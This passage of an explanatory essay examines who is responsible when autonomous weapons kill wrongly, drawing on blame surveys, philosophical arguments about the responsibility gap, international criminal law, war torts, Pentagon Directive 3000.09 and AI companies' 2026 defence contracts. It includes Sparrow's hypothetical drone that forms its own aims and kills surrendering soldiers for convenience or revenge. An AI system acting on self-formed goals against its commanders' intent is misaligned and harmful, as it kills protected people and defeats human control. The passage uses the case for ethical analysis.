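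The answers also depend on what researchers ask. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 people in each. Participants blamed AI systems and humans about equally for the same task, but assigned humans more of the kinds of responsibility that concern the present and future.

Findings on blame for car crashes conflict. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) found that people blamed machine drivers less than human drivers for failing to intervene, and the researchers could not explain why. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* mentions another study in which people judged a crash more harshly when automation had caused it. It also describes a drone dilemma in which launching a strike would risk a child's life and cancelling it would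 risk a terrorist attack. Participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice.

People who oversee machines seem to feel more responsible when they have a choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), the number of actions available to participants affected how morally responsible they thought the overseer was. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference, which suggests that having any alternative mattered more than how many there were. An officer who can only click "approve" may therefore feel less responsible than one who can also reject the target, though the participants were not soldiers choosing whom to attack. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which is about military teams of humans and AI, suggests that operators may feel less responsible when they defer to automation, but calls for more research.

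Autonomy is also hard to vary convincingly in an experiment. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) tried to vary how autonomous a medical AI system seemed, but the change did not have the intended effect on participants and was dropped from the analysis. The paper warns that the failed change doesn't mean perceived autonomy has no influence on blame.

### Support for military AI

Whether people support a weapon is a separate question from whom they would blame for its mistakes. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

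The fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). Jungherr and colleagues point out that support might have been even lower for an offensive weapon.

People who believed that AI benefits society were much more likely to support its military uses, as were those more willing to use military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no association with support for the six uses taken together, but it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system. The objection therefore seems to apply to that kind of weapon and not to military AI as a whole.

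The survey did not ask respondents whom they would blame if one of these systems killed a civilian. Someone could oppose the autonomous system and still hold the commander who deployed it fully responsible, or support it, hoping it would protect soldiers, without knowing who should answer for its errors. Low support for the autonomous system therefore does not show that the public thinks nobody would be responsible.

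## Whether anyone is responsible when the machine selects the target

Surveys show whom people blame for a machine's mistakes, but not who deserves the blame. Some philosophers argue that when a weapon selects its own target, the answer may be nobody, which would leave a responsibility gap. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, says that a gap exists when three things are true:

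- A machine that can decide and act, but cannot itself be responsible, does something.
- Nobody is responsible for what it did.
- If a human had done the same thing, that human would have been responsible.

The first condition excludes floods and landslides, which kill people without any agent acting. The third explains why responsibility gaps seem troubling. When an army replaces a pilot with a program, its attacks still kill people, but no one appears to be to blame for the deaths.

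### Machines that keep learning

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) begins with ordinary machines. He holds that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that a machine's maker passes control to the user by stating in a manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is solely responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

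Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement because their behaviour changes after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films each stretch of ground, records how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on what it had learned on Mars.

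According to Matthias, programmers lose control in stages. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and correct any error. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only test how it behaves. If it keeps learning by trial and error while in use, those tests go out of date, and some errors are unavoidable because the machine improves by making them. Finally, a machine that acts out of its maker's sight may go wrong long before the maker finds out. Matthias includes missile targeting systems among his examples.

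Matthias thinks modern societies can't do without learning machines, so law and moral practice must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap without banning them. His argument is less convincing for weapons, because an army can usually stop a weapon from learning after it leaves the laboratory. If the radar-hunting munition's software no longer changes, engineers can test the exact version that the officer will launch. The argument applies much better to weapons that keep learning in the field, which Wood excludes from his defence of control before launch.

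Matthias also argues that statistics, such as 97% of lifts running within 1% of their best performance, do not help to decide who is responsible when one lift fails. But a company that installs 1,000 of these lifts can expect about 30 to do worse, even if it can't say which. If a worse lift could kill someone, it would be a poor excuse that the company didn't know which one. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a dangerous lift without a warning, but he treats this as a separate matter, while his critics think it is the main one.

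### Sparrow's argument against using the weapons

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war. He imagines a drone that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The drone has not malfunctioned. It knows they want to surrender and has its own reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that it wants revenge for other robots. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime.

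Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. If an autonomous weapon kills, the candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
3. None of them can fairly be held responsible.
4. It is therefore wrong to use the weapon.

He supports the first premise mainly by appealing to respect. Killing people when nobody will take responsibility for the decision treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. The practical reason is that if investigators can't identify anyone responsible for war crimes, nobody can be prosecuted, and armies will have less reason to behave well.

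The programmer is to blame if the killing resulted from negligence. But if a careful programmer warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever uses it anyway takes on the responsibility. Sparrow adds that an autonomous weapon can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

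Armies would prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when artillery shells miss their target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, and would accept it for future ones if "autonomous" meant only "hard to predict". He would presumably hold the officer who launches the radar-hunting munition responsible for the farm workers' deaths. But he thinks the comparison with artillery fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence but don't determine what it does.

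This is the weakest step in the argument. Sparrow says that the sense in which such a weapon "could" attack the wrong target must remain "somewhat mysterious", because explaining it would require a theory of free will. Without an explanation, an army can't tell whether a weapon it wants to buy really chooses or is merely hard to predict, yet that difference is supposed to decide whether the commander is responsible.

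If neither the officer nor the machine can be responsible, any army that uses the weapon must either hold nobody responsible, which wrongs the victims, or punish the officer for something she didn't control, which wrongs her. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes a passage making this argument as the classic statement of the problem.

Sparrow thinks that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the dilemma for a while. But he expects armies to drop the requirement eventually, because combat will become too fast for people and enemies will attack the communication links. He also doubts that we can always blame a pilot who relied on a computer to tell friend from foe, and the Patriot shootdowns support that doubt.

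### The comparison with child soldiers

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions that the commander doesn't fully control, but doesn't understand the moral significance of killing well enough for punishment to be appropriate. Sparrow concludes that there is a region between tools, for which their users are responsible, and adults, who are responsible for themselves. He thinks robots will probably enter this region and finds it hard to imagine them becoming responsible for themselves. The problem doesn't depend on unreliability, since a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill one particular person than a bomb.

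Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, agree that sometimes nobody is fully morally responsible for a killing. Their example is the 1993 murder of the British toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys, assuming the boys' parents couldn't have foreseen it. But they deny that the same is true of child soldiers, because adults put the weapons in their hands. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda and made them fight. Simpson and Müller hold Kony and his adult lieutenants responsible for the unjust killings these children carried out. Similarly, an adult who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is responsible for a resulting crash, even if the learner can almost drive.

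This reply works if the weapon is unfit for its task. It is less helpful if the weapon has passed demanding tests, because lending someone a car is negligent only when the driver isn't ready. When a licensed driver crashes, we don't blame the lender, but we can usually blame the driver. A well-tested weapon is like a licensed driver, except that it can never be at fault. Simpson and Müller therefore need a separate argument for well-tested weapons, which they base on the failure rates we accept from other machines.

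A more radical objection is that no weapon can fall between a tool and an adult. Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, contends that Sparrow's argument presupposes something incoherent, and that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. One way to support this charge is to distinguish two senses in which a weapon might choose. Himmelreich uses "decide" in a thin sense, in which a driverless car decides to stop when a light is about to turn red. The radar-hunting munition decides in this sense, but that excuses nobody, just as a thermostat's "decision" does not excuse a landlord whose tenants freeze. If a weapon chose in the full sense that a soldier does, it could take the blame itself. Sparrow's argument requires a weapon between these two cases, whose choices excuse the officer without making the weapon blameworthy.

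Children show that an agent can be autonomous without being responsible for its actions, so "incoherent" is too strong if it applies to every kind of agent. But we hesitate to treat a child soldier as Kony's tool because the child has fears, loyalties and some idea that killing is wrong. A program that matches radar signals has nothing comparable. Sparrow's middle region may exist even if no current weapon falls within it.

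### Blaming the machine

Hellström predicts that people will hold robots more responsible as the robots' "autonomous power" grows. Autonomous power is how much a machine can do on its own, counting the range of its actions, its awareness of its surroundings and the complexity of its decisions. A landmine is fully autonomous but has very little autonomous power, because it can only sense a footstep and explode. A cruise missile has more, though hardly anyone would call it responsible. Hellström suspects that people might feel differently if the missile talked to its commander on the way and suggested a better target.

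Hellström finds that responsibility also increases with freedom in armies, where a general has more of both than a private. He cites an experiment by Friedman and Millett in which 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for errors such as giving patients too much radiation. Other research suggests that people blame robots less when the robots explain their behaviour. Hellström hopes that designers can use such findings to discourage people from wrongly blaming military robots.

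He accepts that an inclination to blame robots doesn't justify blaming them, and he notes that many researchers fear people will use robots as scapegoats.

Hellström thinks that learning could make it more reasonable to blame a robot. If a robot changed its behaviour in response to praise and blame, it might make sense to "punish" it. Simple forms of such learning already exist in robots that learn from a reward signal. But this shows only that punishment could be useful. An engineer might produce the same improvement by editing the robot's software, and the victims' families would probably not see that as punishment.

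Sparrow considers ways to punish a machine, such as docking its wages if it had any, restraining it, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. He argues that none of these would count as punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that moved us. If we later discovered that it was innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. If a machine did meet the condition, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to avoid risking soldiers.

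The ability to suffer can't be enough to make a machine blameworthy, since babies and dogs suffer and we don't blame them. It may not be necessary either. A person who felt no pain or distress could still understand that surrendering soldiers are protected, and kill them anyway. Understanding seems more important than suffering. To deserve blame, a machine would have to understand why an act was wrong, be able to refrain for that reason, and understand the blame it received. Bellaby's test also requires the machine to be able to question its instructions.

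A weapon can match radar emissions to a profile without any of these abilities. Writing a fluent paragraph about the rights of prisoners would not be enough either, because the weapon might still fire. We would need evidence that it understood the reasons in the paragraph and that they affected what it did. Without such evidence, blaming the machine mainly helps the people who built and launched it.

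### The commander's control over risk

Himmelreich argues that the commander has enough control to be responsible. He changes Sparrow's example slightly. A commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone bombs surrendering soldiers because it mistakes them for legitimate targets. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she could give that meets two conditions:

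- If she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
- If she didn't give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

By this definition she doesn't control the bombing, because on many similar patrols the drone would meet no surrendering soldiers or would recognise them. But suppose about 20 in every 1,000 such patrols end in a wrongful attack. Ordering the patrol then creates a 2% risk of a wrongful attack, which she could avoid by keeping the drone on the ground. She therefore controls the risk, even though she doesn't control the particular harm. Himmelreich thinks this control is part of why she is responsible, provided she really could have chosen not to deploy the drone.

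His account requires less of the machine than the tracking condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose. The outcome only has to depend reliably on the order, and the drone doesn't have to respond to moral reasons.

A commander who imposes a risk of death is arguably responsible for the death if it happens, and not only for the risk. Suppose two commanders send out identical drones on identical evidence, each imposing a 2% risk, and only one of the drones kills anyone. One could object that both commanders are responsible only for the risk, since they imposed the same one. But if someone spins the cylinder of a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, we say that they killed the stranger if it fires. They controlled only a one-in-six chance, but the death is the result of the chance they took.

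The revolver is an easy case because nothing justified the risk. If human pilots would have made wrongful attacks on 5% of the same patrols, the commander has a good reason for using the drone, and it would be odd to blame her as we blame the person with the revolver. On Himmelreich's account, she can be responsible without being blameworthy. She may only owe the victims an explanation and perhaps an apology, which is much less than a war crimes conviction but gives the relatives someone to question.

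Himmelreich deliberately sets aside what the commander knows, so his account does not fully answer the objection that learning weapons are unpredictable. Suppose engineers run 300 test patrols without a single wrongful attack. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident only that the risk of one on any patrol is below about 1%. If the weapon then changes its own software in the field, that figure may no longer hold. The commander still controls whether there is a risk, without knowing how large it is.

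Someone who launches a weapon knowing that its risk of killing prisoners is unknown is reckless unless she limits the worst harm it could do. But if her superiors assured her that the risk was 2% when nobody had measured it, most of the blame belongs to them.

Sparrow's vengeful drone is harder to fit into this account. If commanders know that a type of drone sometimes forms aims of its own, sending one out is like sending out a unit known for killing prisoners. Himmelreich notes that a US Army regulation makes commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". A regulation can't establish moral blame, but these commanders would deserve it because they had a warning. If nobody could have suspected that the drone would want revenge, the commander is no more to blame than one whose reliable sergeant suddenly shoots a prisoner. But the drone, unlike the sergeant, can't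 be blamed either. A true responsibility gap is therefore possible, but only with a machine far more advanced than the radar-hunting munition.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a military conflict. They propose that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility.

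An officer's free agreement to accept responsibility removes one side of Sparrow's dilemma. He feared that punishing the officer would be unfair, but she has much less to complain about if she freely agreed to it. Devitt points out that people are not morally responsible for decisions that others coerced them into, so a lieutenant who signs because her colonel told her to hasn't accepted responsibility.

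It does less for the victims. A general who signs for a weapon, like anyone who agrees to answer for one, becomes accountable for what the weapon does but not guilty of it.

A minister who signs for a weapon, knowing that she will lose her post over a wrongful attack, has a strong reason to demand thorough tests and narrow limits before anyone dies. To enforce those demands, she needs the power to stop the launch. A figurehead without that power would only shield the people who had it by taking the blame for them.

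A minister who accepts responsibility in advance for a weapon she can't fully predict risks her career, but the people in the search area may lose their lives, and nobody asked for their consent. Her willingness to accept responsibility doesn't make the risk to them acceptable. She would also have to show that the risk was low and that there was a good enough reason to impose it.

### Makers and institutions

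Blame may be hard to assign to any individual because so many people contribute. Hellström observes that a robot's software may contain millions of lines of code written by hundreds of programmers. He describes a group of researchers who responded by signing rules that emphasise the responsibility of each researcher, engineer and user.

Individual rules can't catch every failure. Suppose ten offices each produce one part of a weapon, and each accepts a 1% chance that its part will cause a wrongful attack. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one part will do so is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 10%. Every office stayed within a limit that seemed strict, but nobody set a limit for the whole weapon. It seems natural to blame the ministry that organised the work rather than any of the ten offices.

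Some philosophers, including Christian List and Philip Pettit, argue that certain organisations can be responsible in their own right. Himmelreich mentions this view but notes that an organisation, like a weapon, may be able to form plans and act on them without being a moral agent. If so, a defence ministry can't be blamed any more than the weapon can.

Unlike the radar-hunting munition, the ministry can listen to an objection, work out that its rules were bad, change them, explain itself to the relatives and pay compensation. But a ministry has no feelings apart from those of its staff, so it would fail Sparrow's test of suffering just as a machine does. Anyone who wants to blame institutions therefore has to drop that test or treat talk of the ministry's guilt as shorthand for the guilt of the people in it. Dropping the test seems better, since understanding was the more plausible requirement,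 but then we can't rule out blameworthy machines merely because they feel nothing.

Blaming the ministry shouldn't excuse the people who run it. If the official in charge knew that nobody had calculated the overall risk, she is personally to blame for that.

Hellström suggests that a whole society could share responsibility for its war robots. He compares them with road traffic, which kills people every year, though we rarely blame anyone for the choice of a speed limit. But most people endangered by traffic also benefit from it. The people beneath an enemy's drone are more like the pedestrians in Simpson and Müller's example, based on *The Wind in the Willows*, in which only Toads have cars and the Rats, Moles and Badgers have to walk. The Toads can't excuse a pedestrian's death by agreeing among themselves that driving is worth the risk.

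### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Sparrow's first premise is that it is wrong to use a weapon if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody could justly be held responsible. Simpson and Müller think this is the wrong test and that a weapon should be judged by whether it distributes risk fairly.

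Simpson and Müller begin with the example of a bridge. Engineers have to make it reliable enough, given its cost, its usefulness and the danger if it fails. Simpson and Müller call this required reliability its "tolerance level". If someone drives a seven-ton truck across a bridge marked for five tons and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder and probably the inspector are responsible. But nobody is at fault if rain of a kind expected once in 300 years washes the bridge away and the money needed to prevent this was better spent elsewhere.

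They apply the same scheme to weapons. Public authorities set the required reliability, engineers build to it, and commanders use the weapon only within its limits. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the deaths that result. If everyone does their part and the weapon still kills a civilian, nobody is to blame. Someone may still be responsible in a weaker sense, just as a drug company may owe compensation for the known side effects of a useful malaria drug. The scheme covers only weapons whose aims people have set, which excludes Sparrow's vengeful drone.

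A single failure often can't show whether a drug or weapon met its standard. Suppose the standard allows one civilian death for every 100 combatants attacked, and a weapon kills three civilians in attacks on 100 combatants. Somebody is to blame for the weapon's failure to meet the standard, but no inquiry could determine which of the three deaths the standard allowed.

Simpson and Müller set two conditions on using such weapons. The weapon must expose enemy civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as technology can make it. Saving lives overall is not enough, because they deny that a benefit to some people justifies endangering others. The policies below illustrate their reasoning with 20 million people who each face some risk of death. Two of the policies come from the philosopher James Lenman.

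| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the rest | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than they were with no policy. Policy G makes everyone safer, though not equally. Simpson and Müller argue that a good enough autonomous weapon would be like G, because the attacker's soldiers would face no risk and the enemy's civilians would face less than before. Policy H would be fairer, but they think nothing like it is available in war, since using robots always removes one side's soldiers from danger.

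The comparison with G depends on how we measure the risk. Suppose a human force carries out 100 attacks and wrongly kills five civilians. Robots would wrongly kill only two per 100 attacks. But because they are cheap and put no soldiers in danger, the government orders 400 attacks, and they wrongly kill eight civilians even though each attack is safer. Simpson and Müller measure the risk from operations as a whole, so these robots would fail their first condition. A regulator who tested the robots on a range, however, would see only the improvement from five to two per 100 attacks. Simpson and Müller also take seriously the worry that such weapons would make going to war too easy.

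Experts disagree about whether robots would reduce the risk to civilians. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin expects they would, while Noel Sharkey expects the opposite. Simpson and Müller think their conditions are easiest to meet where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as underwater or in air combat. In 2015 they also thought robots might soon be able to tell armoured vehicles from ordinary ones by their heat and shape. They favour regulating such robots rather than banning them.

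Their account exposes a problem in Sparrow's premise. Suppose a badly regulated weapon wrongly kills 100 people, and investigators can trace 80 of the deaths to careless engineers and commanders. A well-regulated weapon wrongly kills 20 people, and nobody is to blame because everyone did their job. If "responsible" means "to blame", Sparrow's test allows the first weapon and forbids the second, although the second is plainly better.

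Sparrow could reply that "responsible" doesn't have to mean "guilty", and that respect for the dead requires only that someone takes responsibility for the decision and can give reasons for it. The well-regulated weapon would then meet this requirement. But so would many weapons that select their own targets, because a commander or minister can explain why she used the weapon and what risk she accepted. So the premise is either too strict or much easier to satisfy than Sparrow thinks.

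He could also say that a commander's explanation doesn't show enough respect if a machine chose the person to kill. Simpson and Müller answer that what counts as disrespect depends largely on convention. Few people now think that killing someone with artillery is more insulting than killing them face to face, and Simpson and Müller expect robots to become just as familiar. But an insult may remain an insult after people stop noticing it, so familiarity alone can't show that killing by robot is respectful.

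## What law and military policy require of humans

When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, the state may owe compensation even if none of its soldiers deserves blame. To convict an officer of a war crime, however, a court has to establish what she intended or knew.

### When a state has to pay

The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Anything its armed forces do in their official role counts as the state's own conduct. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state that violates the law of war to pay compensation if the case demands it.

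If an officer launches a radar-hunting munition and it hits a bus, her state is responsible for the launch, however autonomous the munition was. Showing a breach is harder, because the state can argue that it broke no rule if she took every feasible precaution and expected no excessive harm. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaches the rule of distinction. A software fault that no test could have found raises the same question.

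Victims also have few ways to enforce a claim. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012 it held that Germany was immune in Italian courts from claims over crimes its forces committed in the Second World War. But state responsibility sometimes leads to payment. In 2022, in a case the Democratic Republic of the Congo had filed in 1999, the court ordered Uganda to pay it $325 million for harm caused during the war of 1998 to 2003. The court did not have to convict any soldier to order the payment.

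### Crimes that require intent or knowledge

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. Unless a crime has its own rule, the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events".

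Suppose again that the munition destroys a civilian weather station whose transmitter matches the target profile. Whether the officer committed a war crime depends on what she intended and knew.

| The officer's state of mind | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|
| She wanted to hit the station | Yes |
| She knew the munition was practically certain to hit it | Probably |
| She knew of a 2% risk | Almost certainly not |
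| She had no warning that the station existed | No |

In 2009, when deciding whether to send the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba to trial, judges at the International Criminal Court held that the general rule on intent does not cover people who merely foresee a possible result and accept it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was less demanding in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, which held that a reckless attack on civilians could be a war crime. By that standard, an officer who ignored a serious risk might be guilty, but only if there had been some warning of it.

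Under either approach, therefore, nobody is criminally liable for an unforeseen strike. If the engineers tested the munition properly and the officer set sensible limits, but the munition still misidentified the station as a radar, nobody had the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a war crime requires.

The law is less clear about someone who orders many launches. A general who sends out 1,000 patrols, each with a 2% risk of a wrongful attack, can expect about 20 wrongful attacks and be almost certain of at least one. The general therefore seems to know that wrongful attacks will happen in the ordinary course of events. But a general who orders thousands of artillery rounds can be just as sure that some will land in the wrong place, and war crimes trials usually examine particular attacks. The prosecution would have a stronger case if the general knew that the weapon made far more mistakes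 than the alternatives and chose it anyway.

Weapons with human crews can also leave a gap in criminal responsibility. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none, and the general in charge of US Central Command said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Autonomy could make such cases more common by increasing the number of attacks that nobody specifically foresaw.

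An officer who avoids a war crimes charge may still face other penalties. American military law, for example, punishes dereliction of duty even when it results from neglect. An officer could face that charge if she did not bother to read the report about the weather station, but not if she had been careful.

### Command responsibility

Commanders can be guilty of crimes that they neither ordered nor wanted. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for a crime by forces under her effective control if three things are true:

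- She knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known.
- She failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it or to have the culprits investigated.
- The crime resulted from her failure to control her forces properly.

Command responsibility can rest on what a commander should have known, which is a much lower standard than intent, but it applies only if someone under the commander committed a crime. An autonomous munition cannot commit one, because it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. If the officer who launched it also committed no crime, there is no crime for which her commander could be responsible.

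The same problem arises with a commander who knows that her officers miss about 60 of every 100 wrong targets that software recommends. Officers who honestly overlook an error have not committed a war crime, so she is not liable under command responsibility, however serious the risk she accepted. A prosecutor would have to charge her for her own decision to run the process and prove intent or knowledge.

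Command responsibility applies when soldiers use the weapon criminally. If a lieutenant deliberately sets a munition's target profile to match ambulances, and his colonel ignores two reports about it, the lieutenant has committed a war crime and the colonel can be held criminally responsible for it. The munition's level of autonomy makes no difference to either charge.

Lawmakers could extend the doctrine of command responsibility by treating an autonomous weapon as a subordinate. An officer would then be guilty if she should have known that the weapon was about to attack civilians. However, this would turn carelessness into a war crime for users of autonomous weapons but not for artillery crews. The change would still not cover a strike that no careful officer could have foreseen.

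### War torts

In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposes that states should have to pay for serious violations of international humanitarian law, even when no individual can be found guilty of a crime. She calls these violations "war torts". National legal systems distinguish crimes from torts, which are wrongs for which the victim can claim compensation. A driver who injures someone, for example, may have to pay even if no prosecutor would charge her. International law has war crimes but no well-developed counterpart to torts.

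For autonomous weapons, she argues for strict liability, meaning the state would have to pay even if no one proved it was at fault. National laws often apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. States have also accepted it in a 1972 treaty, which makes a state that launches a space object liable for any damage the object causes on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million.

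War torts would help when criminal law can hold no one responsible. If a munition attacked a bus because of a fault that no test could have found, the state would have to compensate the victims' families, who would not need to examine secret software or prove what an officer knew. The state would also have a reason to look for faults before launch, because it would have to pay for the harm caused by any it missed.

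The strength of that reason depends on the size of the payments. If a state paid $50,000 for each wrongful death, 20 deaths would cost it $1 million, far less than the roughly $4 million price of a modern Patriot interceptor. An army might treat such payments as a minor running cost. Higher payments would deter better, but they would also make states less willing to join the scheme or admit that a weapon was theirs.

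A compensation scheme limited to autonomous weapons may also be unfair to some victims. A family would receive compensation if an autonomous munition hit their bus by mistake, but perhaps nothing if a pilot did. Crootof could reply that autonomous weapons need the rule most, because a court is less likely to have someone it can convict. That supports covering autonomous weapons first, but it does not give the pilot's victims a reason to accept being left out.

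Compensation would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone we can fairly hold responsible for the killing. Crootof proposes war torts alongside criminal trials, and a state that pays for a death can still prosecute an officer who caused it deliberately.

### The Pentagon's directive

Armed forces also make their own rules. The best known for these weapons is US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who authorise or operate these weapons have a separate duty to act with appropriate care and obey the law of war.

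The US standard of "appropriate" human judgement is deliberately flexible. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Mako and Al-Thani, Lieber Institute, 2026) reports the American view that the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a weapon. A defence against drones may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition over a city. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government said that human judgement does not require manual control and can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The officer's choice of search area, hours and target profile could therefore be enough, even without a data link.

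Mako and Al-Thani also write that operators must be able to intervene and override the system when necessary, which goes further than the directive. The definition of autonomous weapons the United States repeated at the UN talks in 2024 covers weapons that engage targets without further intervention, including but not limited to those with a supervising operator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

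Some of them do need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The reviewers are two under secretaries and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its users intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. The 2023 version exempts several kinds of weapon from this review:

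- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles against such objects
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment

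The deputy secretary of defence can also waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need.

Phalanx is exempt from review because it defends a crewed ship under supervision. The radar-hunting munition would need a review because it is sent out to search for targets. Software that recommends buildings as targets to an officer who has twenty seconds to consider each one would usually not need a review, because the officer formally selects the target.

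The Pentagon's directive requires human judgement at some stage, but not human control over each attack. It also assigns duties to the people who build, approve and use weapons. But it is internal policy, so victims cannot sue under it, and a future secretary of defence could rewrite it. In May 2026 Mako and Al-Thani still described the 2023 version as the foundation of the American approach. The Pentagon's more visible change that year was to its contracts with AI companies.

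### What AI companies agreed to

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" clauses into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute became public in February.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in a statement on 26 February. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He wrote that they might prove critical for national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them and proper safeguards did not yet exist. He accepted partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

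This position requires human control, at least until the models improve, but does not specify how good that control has to be. An officer who approves a target every twenty seconds is in the loop, so Anthropic's exception would not clearly prevent the army from using Claude to recommend targets to her. The exception also did not settle who would be responsible for a wrongful strike.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described one of its principles as "human responsibility for the use of force", including for autonomous weapons. The company also listed using its technology to direct autonomous weapons as one of its red lines. But the contract clause that OpenAI published is narrower. It allows all lawful uses, and rules out independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires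 human control".

The effect of OpenAI's clause depends on what "human control" means. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate levels of human judgement, but it lets the Pentagon field weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. If "human control" means approval of each attack, no general American policy requires it, so the clause prohibits very little. If it means the judgement that the directive requires, the clause repeats a duty the Pentagon already had. In either case, OpenAI's terms emphasise human responsibility more than a fixed amount of human control.

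OpenAI also relied on technical arrangements, saying that its models would run only in the cloud, under safeguards it operated, and not on devices such as drones. This is an obstacle to putting a model inside a munition that flies without a data link, but it does much less to prevent a model in a data centre from choosing targets for people to approve. The company also said that the contract fixes the relevant policies as they stood at the time, so a looser directive issued later would not change its terms.

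The Pentagon maintained that it did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. This position has some merit, because voters can remove a government and courts can review its actions, whereas a company sets its own terms of use. But a manufacturer often knows best what its product can't do, and a commander who ignored its written warning could not claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

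### From the 2019 principles to a draft

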